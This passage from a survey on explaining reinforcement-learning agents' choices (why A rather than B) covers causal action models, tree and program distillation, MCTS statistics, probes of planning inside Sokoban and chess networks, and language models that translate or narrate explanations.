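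Madumal and colleagues call this graph an action influence model. Unlike in an ordinary causal graph, every arrow is labelled with an action and applies only when the agent takes that action. For example, the numbers of supply depots ($S$) and barracks ($B$) affect the number of units the agent has ($N$) only when it trains marines. The arrows end at the quantities that earn rewards, which are the enemy units and buildings destroyed.

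The graph gives only the direction of each effect. To estimate its size, a program fits equations by regression to steps recorded during training, such as

$$N = F_{\text{train}}(S, B)$$

A step in which the agent trained marines updates only the equations for that action.

To answer "Why did it build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. More depots allow more units, which destroy more of the enemy. From a longer chain, the program keeps only the quantity that the action changes directly, the rewards, and the quantities just before the rewards. Madumal and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation, a term that in model reconciliation means the shortest sufficient set of corrections.

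For "Why not build a barracks?", the program compares two chains:

1. It takes the chain for the depot, with the current values: one depot, two barracks and 22 units.
2. It takes the chain for the barracks, with the values under which the agent would have chosen to build one. In the example, these include three depots.
3. It keeps the quantities that differ, here only the number of depots.

The answer is that a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This leaves out the most useful fact, that the agent would apparently switch to barracks once it had three depots. It is also unclear where the 3 comes from, because by the paper's definition the program recalculates only the quantities that follow from building a barracks, and the number of depots isn't one of them.

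### Adding the agent's choices and its next steps

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by using them to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program calculated how much the quantity would change, then predicted the action with the largest change. This is a rough test, because an agent doesn't have to choose the action with the largest effect, and the changes may be in different units.

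A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the equations describe the environment, so they can show that an action is sensible but not what led the agent to pick it. The paper therefore adds a decision tree trained on the agent's recorded choices, with no more leaves (end points) than there are actions.

| Task | Number of actions | Correct predictions, causal equations (best of three types) | Correct predictions, small tree |
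|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2 | 86% | 97% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 70% | 89% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74% | 82% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72% | 73% |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 57% | 68% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 95% | 97% |

The small tree did better on every task, though only slightly on Lunar Lander. The Cart Pole tree has at most two leaves, so it can contain only one test, yet it matched the agent 97% of the time.

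The tree is also used to find the contrast between A and B. In one StarCraft situation, the agent has three barracks and builds a depot (A) rather than another barracks (B). The tree selects a depot when there are at most five units and more than two barracks. Starting with the test nearest the leaf, the program moves the tested value just past its threshold and checks whether the tree now selects B. Changing the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99 is enough. The program then checks that the number of barracks lies on B's causal chain and contrasts the two values, which means that the agent would have built a barracks if it had two or fewer.

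The follow-up paper also adds to each explanation a later action that the current one makes possible, called the distal action. People often mentioned such actions when they explained the StarCraft agent's behaviour themselves, for example that it needs barracks so that it can train soldiers. A separate neural network predicts the distal action from recorded sequences of play, and the explanation includes it only if it lies on the current action's causal chain. One resulting answer is that the agent trains marines "to enable the action attack". Such an answer would help someone who sees the delivery robot unload its cargo and doesn't realise that this allows it to cross the bridge.

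That StarCraft answer also includes the claim that the agent has fewer units than the "optimal number 18". But in the accompanying example, the tree would choose differently at a value of 5, and such a boundary shows only where the tree's choice changes, not which number is best.

### Copying the network into a tree or program

A tree with one leaf per action is too crude for many tasks. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed a method called VIPER for training larger ones:

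1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these records to the old ones, and train a new tree with more weight on situations where a mistake would be costly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in situations the network would never have reached. The weight in step 4 is

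$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the network keeps control, so $w(s)$ is the loss from the worst possible action. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that achieved a perfect score. An earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

Suppose a decision tree built to imitate the delivery robot first checks for a barrier beside the bridge. If there is one, the tree chooses the road. Otherwise it checks the load, choosing the road if the load is over 20 kilograms and the bridge if it isn't. Today there is a barrier and the robot is carrying 30 kilograms.

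The barrier is enough to answer "Why the road?", because it leads to the road whatever the load. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for questioning decision trees, calls this a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of facts that fixes the tree's output whatever the other facts are. But the barrier is only part of the answer to "When would it have taken the bridge?" The tree's paths to the road and the bridge split at the barrier test, but even without the barrier the robot would be too heavy. The program therefore has to list every condition on the tree's path to the bridge that today's situation fails. If several paths lead to the bridge, it can choose the one with the fewest failed conditions.

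A copy can also be a short program. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for readable programs that drive a simulated racing car much as a trained network does. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 small policies from existing networks. One of them is for Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The program has a formula for each action and takes the action with the highest result. Subtracting the formula for pushing right from the one for pushing left gives

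$$1.732\,x - 39.067\,v + 0.521$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity, negative when it rolls left. The program prefers left to right if the result is positive. With the car near the bottom of the valley ($x = -0.5$) and rolling left ($v = -0.02$), the result is 0.436. If the car were standing still there, the result would be −0.345 and the program would push right. So the answer to "Why left rather than right?" is that the car was already rolling left.

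Few copies are this simple. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's trees can be too deep for people to follow, even though a computer can always list the conditions behind an action. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4% less reward than the network it copied. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that some of VIPER's trees could be smaller and perform just as well, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to prune a copied tree step by step.

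A small, accurate copy may not be available for harder tasks. Kohler and colleagues' policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short of them on simulated robots and Atari games.

### How much does agreement prove?

Researchers often measure a copy's faithfulness by how often it chooses the same action as the original. Bastani and colleagues use a corridor puzzle to show that this measure can be misleading. The best policy walks left and turns off at one particular spot to collect a reward. A copy that always walks left is wrong only at that spot but earns nothing, while one that always walks right is wrong almost everywhere but reaches another reward that is nearly as large.

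The same problem affects explanations. If the delivery robot makes 100 decisions on a trip and only one is at the fork, a copy can agree with it 99% of the time and still be wrong about the choice between the road and the bridge. A better measure for a single question, used in *ReasonX*, is how often the copy and the original agree among the cases that reach the same leaf.

A copy can also play well without choosing the same actions as the original. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a tree that did better than the original agent in the Atari game Road Runner, even though it chose the same action only 54.7% of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man, another copy played badly but agreed with its original 82.9% of the time, which makes it the better of the two for explaining what an original agent did.

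High agreement is also easy to achieve if the agent's actions vary little. *ReShap* (2026), which measures agreement for three kinds of copy, leaves out one result in each of two games because the recorded agent had taken the same action every time. A rule that always chose that action would agree perfectly without explaining why the agent chose it.

Even a copy that seems perfect can behave differently in rare situations. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that didn't lose any of its test games. Bastani and colleagues then searched for a losing case with a program that checks logical formulas. They found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle may swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't fail in that case, so someone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly concluded that the network had the same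 fault.

### Answers in the questioner's own terms

Trees and causal graphs need quantities that are meaningful to a user, such as the load or the number of barracks. Some agents work directly from pixels or a game's memory and have no such quantities. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user supplies concepts, such as "on a ladder", and a program learns from examples to detect whether each one holds. The method also needs a simulator of the task.

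In one example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key, and the user asks why it doesn't just walk left.

1. The program runs the user's plan in the simulator until it fails. Here the failure comes when the player walks into the skull.
2. It lists the concepts that are false at that moment, including "no skull on the left". Each is a possible missing condition.
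3. It takes random steps from situations in the two plans to generate similar situations, and tries walking left in each.
4. If walking left works although a listed concept is false, that concept can't be a necessary condition, so the program drops it.
5. It reports the most probable concept that remains: walking left failed because there was a skull on the left.

If no concept remains, the program reports that the user's vocabulary isn't sufficient to explain the failure.

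The program also gives a confidence in each condition. Let $p$ be the initial probability that the concept is a necessary condition, and $f$ the share of all situations in which it is true. If the action works in $n$ situations and the concept is true in all of them, then with perfect detection and independent samples, the confidence is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,f^n}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5. If the concept is true in 20% of situations, two successes raise the confidence to 0.96. If it is true in 99% of situations, even 100 successes raise it only to 0.73, because the concept would usually have been true anyway.

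The program found the right condition for all four Montezuma foils, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for three and 0.86 for the fourth. The low figures came from conditions that nearly always hold, such as the absence of a skull. The program had ruled out every other concept on the list, but a user who saw only "50% confident" would probably distrust a correct answer.

If B works but costs more, the program searches for concepts that explain the cost. For each step of the user's plan, it finds the lowest cost of that action among sampled situations where a given concept is true. It uses as few concepts as it can, and stops when the total of these minimum costs exceeds the cost of the agent's whole plan. In a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, the user suggests attacking the skull. The program answers that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, whereas the agent's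 whole plan costs 20.

The researchers tested the cost method on two versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the average confidence was above 0.99. Those figures may be too high because the calculation treats the concepts as independent, although the players who supplied them often described the same thing in different ways. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that in more complex environments, the user's concepts may not be enough to describe when actions work and what they cost.

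### Are these the agent's own reasons?

The main objection to surrogate models is that they can predict an agent's choices correctly and still misstate the reasons for them. If a warning sign always stands beside the barrier, a decision tree could test for the sign and agree with the robot's network on every trip, even though the network doesn't use the sign. The tree's explanation, "because there was a warning sign", would be wrong. *Why2Speak* (2026) similarly points out that when a language model explains its actions, the stated reason can match the correct one without reflecting the computation behind the decision.

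In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show that this worry applies in practice. They trained 100 networks on the same data to drive a simulated taxi, changing only the random starting point. A formal check showed that 82 of them behaved identically when the task was to complete five jobs. A tree that copied one of these networks on that task would copy the other 81 equally well.

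But the networks differed internally. A gradient-based measure indicated, for example, that some depended more on the fuel level than on the taxi's horizontal position, while others depended more on the position. This is fairly weak evidence, since such measures can mislead and the published rankings mostly reorder the same few features. Stronger evidence came when Gross and colleagues required the taxi to complete more jobs. Of five networks that had behaved identically, one always completed seven jobs, one did so 94% of the time, one did so 18% of the time, and two never did, so one tree couldn't have predicted all of these results.

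The best reply is that many questions are about the task rather than the network. If someone asks whether the bridge would have worked, the answer doesn't depend on how the robot chose the road.

| Question | About | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Would the bridge have worked, and if not, why not? | The task | Run the foil in a simulator and look for a missing condition |
| Would the bridge have cost more? | The task | Compare the costs in the simulator |
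| What does unloading make possible? | The task | Follow a causal graph, if it is correct |
| What made the robot take the road? | The network | Test the network itself; a tree can suggest what to test |
| Would it cross if the barrier had no stripes? | The network | Run the network on that situation |

Sreedharan and colleagues answer questions of the first two kinds. They assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its model of the task, so a good reason against B is also a reason for the agent to avoid it. The robot that avoids an open, quicker bridge because of a striped barrier breaks this assumption, and the simulator will find no missing condition or extra cost. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could then switch to the user's plan, but this would correct the decision without explaining it.

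The objection no longer applies if the tree replaces the network and chooses the actions itself. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees for this purpose because it is much easier to prove that a tree is safe than that a network is. The simplified Pong tree's losing case would then be a real fault, but one that people can find and repair. Bastani's team added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer move in that case, then proved that the new tree never loses.

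## How does an agent that looks ahead answer, and can a plan be found inside a network?

A surrogate model can misstate an agent's reasons because researchers fit it afterwards. An agent that looks ahead partly avoids this problem because it tries out both A and B before each choice and can keep the results.

The best-known method of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search, which programs use to play board games and to plan routes. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

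1. **Selection.** Start from the present situation and follow the tree downwards, choosing actions that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching an action that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. **Simulation.** Continue from there, often with random actions, until the task ends or a limit is reached.
4. **Backpropagation.** Add the result to the running average of every action on the path.

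A common rule for the first step is to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{X}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar{X}_a$ is the action's average result so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it (its visits), and $N$ is the total number of visits to the situation. The constant $c$ sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

Suppose the delivery robot simulates 1,000 trips. It loses 9 points on each trip by road. On each bridge trip, it loses 5 points for time and noise, plus another 60 if it gets stuck.

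| Action | Visits | Average result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 900 | −9 | The robot always arrived |
| Bridge | 100 | −11 | The robot arrived 90 times and got stuck 10 times |

If $c$ is 11.4, the rule adds 1 point to the road and 3 to the bridge. This brings both to −8, so the search gives them about equal priority.

This record can support a better answer than a Q-value alone. The robot can reply that it got stuck on 10 of the 100 bridge trips it simulated. That reply is faithful because those trips produced the −11 that counted against the bridge. A program can also read an expected line of play for each option from the tree by following the most-visited action at every step.

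### Why is the tree hard to use?

A real tree can have thousands of nodes, most of them about the options that looked best, so it may contain very little about B. If the robot had simulated only five bridge trips and got stuck once, the bridge's average would be −17. The search would then run few bridge simulations for a while, and if time ran out, −17 would be the final estimate for the bridge.

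A program can fix this by searching further from B after someone asks about it. The new figure of −11 would be a better estimate of B's merit, but it would not be the reason for the original choice, so a faithful answer would have to give the old figure too.

Averages can also hide a single strong reply. Suppose a move in a board game allows ten replies, of which nine lose for the opponent and one wins. After one simulation of each, the move's average is 0.8 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), but a good opponent would choose the winning reply. The search gradually concentrates on that reply, but the earlier results remain in the average.

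Finally, the search may not choose the action with the best average. Many programs choose the one with the most visits, since a high average from a few simulations may be luck. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, give an example from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a larger version of noughts and crosses. Their program, which generates explanations from the search's statistics, chose the move I5 after 24,465 rounds of search.

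| Move | Visits | Average result | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I5 | 4,922 | 0.0809 | 54.04% |
| G4 | 2,749 | 0.0589 | 52.94% |
| H5 | 1,122 | 0.0098 | 50.49% |

The last column converts the average $x$ into a percentage using $(1+x)/2$. (Kowalski and colleagues give the percentage only for I5.)

The program chose I5 rather than G4 because I5 had more visits and a better average. This accurately explains the choice, but it's weak evidence that I5 is the better move, since the averages differ by only 0.022. If the simulated games were independent, chance alone could easily produce a difference that size.

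A third move, G5, had an estimated chance of winning 0.02 percentage points higher than I5's. The program explains that it passed over G5 because G5 had fewer visits. That is correct, but someone who doesn't know how the search works would also need to know why visits matter.

### Proven results and other evidence

Some versions of the search keep track of what they have proved. When a simulated line reaches the end of the game, the result is certain, and the program can pass it back up the tree. Each move then has a pessimistic bound, the worst result it can lead to with best play, and an optimistic bound, the best. On the agent's own turn, each bound is the highest among the available moves. On the opponent's turn, it is the lowest. Move A is certainly at least as good as B if

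$$\text{pess}(A) \ge \text{opt}(B)$$

In the Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe example, the bounds for all three moves in the table were still −1 and 1, so the search had proved nothing about them.

The bounds are more useful near the end of a game. In a game of Breakthrough, a race to get a piece across the board, the chosen move had an average equivalent to a 73% chance of winning, against 70% for one alternative. The search had also proved that the chosen move won in two turns, which is a far better reason for choosing it than the small difference in averages. In a game of Connect Four, one rejected move had an average equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, but the search had proved that it lost.

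Other additions to the search give context. One records how well each move does on average, regardless of the position, and another records how well it does as a reply to the opponent's last move. In a second game of Breakthrough, three other moves did clearly better on average than the chosen one, but the chosen move was by far the best reply. A person could learn something about the game from that contrast.

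But more statistics don't always make a better explanation. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row), the program described the position as balanced but also listed 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. It chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning over one with an estimated 100%. Its explanation was that the rejected move scored about 3% worse on a different measure, which counts every simulated game where the move appears at any later point. A more likely reason is that the 100% came from a handful of simulations, since the 220 moves it didn't choose averaged only 16 visits each.

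Kowalski and colleagues present these examples as a proof of concept and haven't tested them with users. Their program needs no game-specific knowledge, so it can run on more than 1,400 games.

### Asking the tree a question in logic

A program can check whether a particular statement is true of the tree, instead of showing people statistics. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) does this for a service that assigns passengers to vehicles. In computation tree logic, $A$ means "on every branch", $E$ "on at least one branch", $G$ "at all times" and $F$ "at some time". For the delivery robot, $AG\,(\text{not stuck})$ is true of the road but false of the bridge.

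A dispatcher might ask why the passenger wasn't assigned to the green vehicle. The program first checks the hard constraints, such as whether the number of people on board ($v_o$) always stays within the vehicle's capacity ($v_c$):

$$AG\,(v_o \le v_c)$$

If no branch breaks a hard constraint, the program checks whether the vehicle would pick up and drop off the passenger on time, and measures how often and how badly each rule fails. In one sample answer, the vehicle arrives 19 to 27 minutes late in about 10% of the simulated futures. If the search hardly explored the green vehicle, the dispatcher can ask for more information, and the program extends the tree from that point.

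A broken hard constraint is a faithful reason, because the search can't choose an action that breaks one. Lateness is a less certain reason, because the search maximised a weighted sum of completed trips and punctuality and didn't use the dispatcher's threshold for being late. The green vehicle could fail that threshold and still have been rejected for another reason. To show that lateness made the difference, the program would also have to check the chosen vehicle against the threshold. "On every branch" covers only the futures that the search tried.

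In a survey, 82 people rated these answers higher than a map of the vehicles and a picture of the search tree. The survey measured whether people felt they understood, but didn't test their understanding.

The 2024 program accepts only questions that fit its templates. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, let dispatchers ask in their own words:

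1. A language model sorts the question into one of 26 types and translates it into variables and logic.
2. Ordinary code checks the tree. Some questions need one node, some need an average over many, and some need a comparison of two branches.
3. A language model turns the result into an answer.

They tested the framework on 620 questions, using an automatic measure of factual consistency. It raised the share of consistent answers from 26% to 68% with the language model Llama 3.1, and from 42% to 72% with OpenAI's GPT models. Even with the framework, more than a quarter of the answers failed the check.

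Someone has to write new logic and new checks for each task. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) removes that step and gives a language model the tree's statistics directly. The paper tests the method on 21 questions about Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. The language model identified the right state for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. This is a serious weakness when the question is about a particular B.

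In their sample answer, one reason given for going left rather than down is that going down had a 34.1% risk, but the answer later lists the risk as 78.4% for down and 58.4% for left. If the first figure were right, going down would have been much safer than going left. The answer also leaves out the fourth direction, up. These errors may be due to Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and a newer model might not make them. But the researchers checked only whether the answers mentioned the key evidence, which wouldn't necessarily catch a wrong number.

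### When a network guides the search

Many strong game programs combine tree search with a neural network. The network does two jobs. Its policy output gives each move a prior, an initial probability that tells the search where to look. Its value output estimates who will win from a position, which replaces the random simulations. A common selection rule is to choose the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

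where $Q(s,a)$ is the move's average value so far and $P(a)$ its prior. If B's prior is 1% and A's is 90%, B's bonus is 90 times smaller when both have the same number of visits. The search may then hardly look at B.

An answer from such a program therefore has several sources.

| Part of the answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "After B, the opponent can take the rook" | The search, using the rules of the game |
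| "This line ends in checkmate" | The rules |
| "The position at the end of this line favours the opponent" | The network's value estimate |
| "The search tried B only 12 times" | The network's prior and the results of those 12 tries |

The first two parts are easy for a person to check. The others depend on the network's estimates, which the tree does not explain.

In the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, the balance between the network's prior and the search can change which move the engine plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected puzzles where Leela's network by itself plays a wrong move, usually a quiet one instead of a winning sacrifice. If the engine evaluates only one position, it plays the move the network ranks first. With the longer search that produces Leela's training data, the correct move got the most visits in 99.4% of these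 puzzles. So if the engine plays the quiet move after a very short search, it does so because of the network's prior, not because the search found a flaw in the sacrifice.

### Finding a plan in a network that plays Sokoban

Some networks choose good actions without an external search program. If such a network plans internally, researchers might be able to read the plan and use it to explain the choice.

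Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error and had no explicit model of the game. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

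They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. For each board square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, or that the player never would. Another did the same for the direction in which the player would next push a box off the square. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for that square. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed much of this information.

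Together, the predictions form routes across the board. In some examples, the network began a direct route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

A probe can pick up information that the network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also changed the routes. They built levels with a short route (A), which the network normally took, and a long one (B). At the squares on the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the right direction. If $g$ is the activity at a square and $w_k$ the probe's pattern for answer $k$, the change is simply

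$$g' = g + w_k$$

The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover its three layers.

| Route changed | With the probe's patterns | With random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is strong evidence that the internal routes affect what the network does. It also resembles forcing the foil into a planner, because the network often went on to complete a plan for B. But it doesn't explain why the network had chosen A.

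### Why the network picks one route over another

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, come closer to answering that. They studied a similar Sokoban network and found that they could read its routes without probes. Particular sets of numbers, which they call path channels, each represent movement in one direction across the board. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

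1. It marks the first few squares of possible routes beside the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Going straight produces a stronger signal than turning.
3. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens it, so that another route can grow.
4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

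The researchers tested individual steps by interfering with them. When they made the signal at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

With this mechanism, the network usually takes the shorter route because it finishes building that route sooner. This is a surprising answer to "Why A rather than B?" because the network loses 0.1 points for every step, which makes "because A is shorter" the natural explanation. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels represent a route's length.

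To check this, researchers started the network with two partial routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the 13-step route because that route's signal was stronger when it reached the target. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, the network chose the short route. The partial routes were artificial, but the experiment shows that "A is shorter" and "the network finished A first" are different reasons, and that the second describes the mechanism better.

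The mechanism can also explain why the network misses a good B. Signals fade as a route gets longer, and the network learned on small boards. It failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, but when the researchers strengthened the relevant connections by 20%, it solved them up to 25 by 25. So on the larger levels, the network missed the route because the signal faded before the route was complete, not because it judged the route to be bad.

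The researchers can't explain why moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which route the network picks. They found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks, but all four had the same design and played the same game.

### Does a chess network compare A with B?

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without its search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. A probe could use the network's activity to predict, with 92% accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

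They then tested whether the network uses this information. They changed the board slightly, for example by adding a piece, and recorded the network's activity. Next, they ran the network on the original board but replaced its activity at one square with the recorded version. Doing this in a middle layer, at the square where the follow-up move would land, had an average effect large enough to cut the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller at most other squares.

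This supports an answer to "Why A?", such as "because it prepares checkmate with the rook", but not to "Why not B?", because Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this directly, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the activity at the square where B's follow-up move would land often made the network more likely to choose A, and vice versa. The choice therefore seems to depend partly on what each move leads to. This is the closest evidence so far that a chess network compares lines of play, but it comes from positions where the two moves were nearly tied. Cruz also accepts that the experiments can't show for certain whether the network is planning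 or recognising complex patterns.

Even if a network looks ahead correctly, the result may not decide its move. To study the puzzles that Leela's network gets wrong, Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move it would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network favoured the winning move at some intermediate layer but finally played a different one. The tests that Jenner and colleagues had used showed that the network still represented the winning line and that this line still affected its output.

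Suppose A is the quiet move that the network played and B is the winning sacrifice. When the researchers gave the network the positions after each move, its value estimate was higher for B in 97% of the puzzles, so a look-ahead explanation that B leads to a worse position would be false. They argue that the later layers favour safe moves and override the result of the look-ahead. When they weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

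That is good evidence for their explanation, but the change may have done more than remove an override. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that the original had solved. Winning moves in chess puzzles are often sacrifices, so making the network play more boldly in general would help it solve many puzzles.

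These studies show that an internal plan can be part of a faithful answer if researchers also test whether it determined the choice. For the Sokoban network, they can sometimes say why the network didn't choose B, for example because a wall blocked it or because A's signal was stronger. For the chess network, they can show that B's consequences mattered, or that a preference for safety probably outweighed them, but they can't yet trace the whole comparison. Both kinds of answer took expert work on games where each part of the network's activity corresponds to a square on the board. There may be no such correspondence in the network of a delivery robot that works from camera images.

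## What do language models add, and can they explain their own actions?

Most of the methods described so far produce output that few users could read without help, such as a set of conflicting goals, a path through a decision tree or a pattern in a network's activity. Language models can turn this output into ordinary sentences, but their role varies. As a translator, the model converts the user's question into a formal query and the computed answer back into words. As a narrator, it receives data about another agent and writes the explanation itself. The model can also be the agent, choosing actions and then giving reasons for them.

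### Translating questions about plans

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) added a translator to the method that explains plans by finding conflicting goals. In its small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so only one is possible, and the current plan includes the match. The parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

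1. A language model classifies this as a "How can this goal be achieved?" question and matches "cook dinner" to a goal on its list.
2. The interface shows the parent how it has understood the question.
3. A conventional algorithm finds the minimal sets of goals that the parent could drop to make dinner possible. Here there is only one, which contains just the match.
4. Another language model receives the question and this result, and replies that the parent would need to cancel the match.

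The language models don't plan, so the content of the answer comes from the algorithm. The same is true of the system that answers questions about search trees by checking logical formulas.

If the user mentions something that isn't on the list of goals, such as never taking the children shopping, a language model first has to write it as a new formal goal. "Why not the bridge?" would need this step unless "use the bridge" was already one of the goals.

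The system, which used GPT-4.1-mini, was tested on a harder version with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Of 131 participants, 66 could type their own questions or pick from a language model's suggestions. The other 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and got answers from templates. The two groups scored about the same, averaging 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27. The language-model group asked half as many questions, partly because one typed question could trigger several queries.

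The researchers checked 100 questions by hand and found that the translator had correctly identified both the type of question and the goals in 91. Most of the errors were about where to send the question. Some questions triggered an unnecessary request for clarification. In other cases, the translator treated a new question as a follow-up and skipped the calculation, which is riskier because the user may get a fluent answer that isn't based on any calculation. Accuracy may be lower for questions that people write themselves, since participants had picked 62% of all their questions from the suggestions.

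The study did not test two parts of the translation. The researchers switched off the step that writes new goals so that everyone would have the same task, and they didn't measure whether the final wording matched the algorithm's result.

### Why not let the language model plan?

Fouilhé and colleagues justify this division of labour by saying that language models can't reliably solve complex planning tasks alone, but that is out of date as a general claim. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which they cite as support, now reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

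In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote general plans for 13 kinds of task, each meant to solve every task of its kind. For 12 of them, it also wrote a proof that the plan does so, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

Performance is still uneven. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates on three kinds of task, ranging from 56% to 98% for Claude 4.6 and from 6% to 64% for GPT-5.2. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that the best system solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When agents had to act step by step, the best result was 40%. The systems recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. But the models tested included the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these results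 are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

There is still good reason to use a conventional algorithm for contrastive questions, because the answer often claims that no plan with B is better, or that none exists, and being good at finding plans isn't enough to prove either claim. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked and checked each one with a separate program. They say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan. The planners also ran on a single processor core and cost a tiny fraction of what the language models did.

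### Narrating another agent's behaviour

A language model that writes its own explanation of an agent's actions has more room to invent reasons than one that only rewords an existing explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using agents that followed hand-written rules so that the researchers knew the right explanation for every action.

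In their search-and-rescue game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents' strategy is either to deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them or to explore every room first. The researchers asked GPT-4 to explain what an agent was doing when its move fit both strategies, and varied the information they gave it. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the right strategy. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

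| What GPT-4 received | Agent rescues first | Agent explores first |
|---|---|---|
| The situation and a description of the task | 70% | 0% |
| Recorded situations and actions as well | 60% | 0% |
| A path through a decision tree that copies the agent | 90% | 90% |

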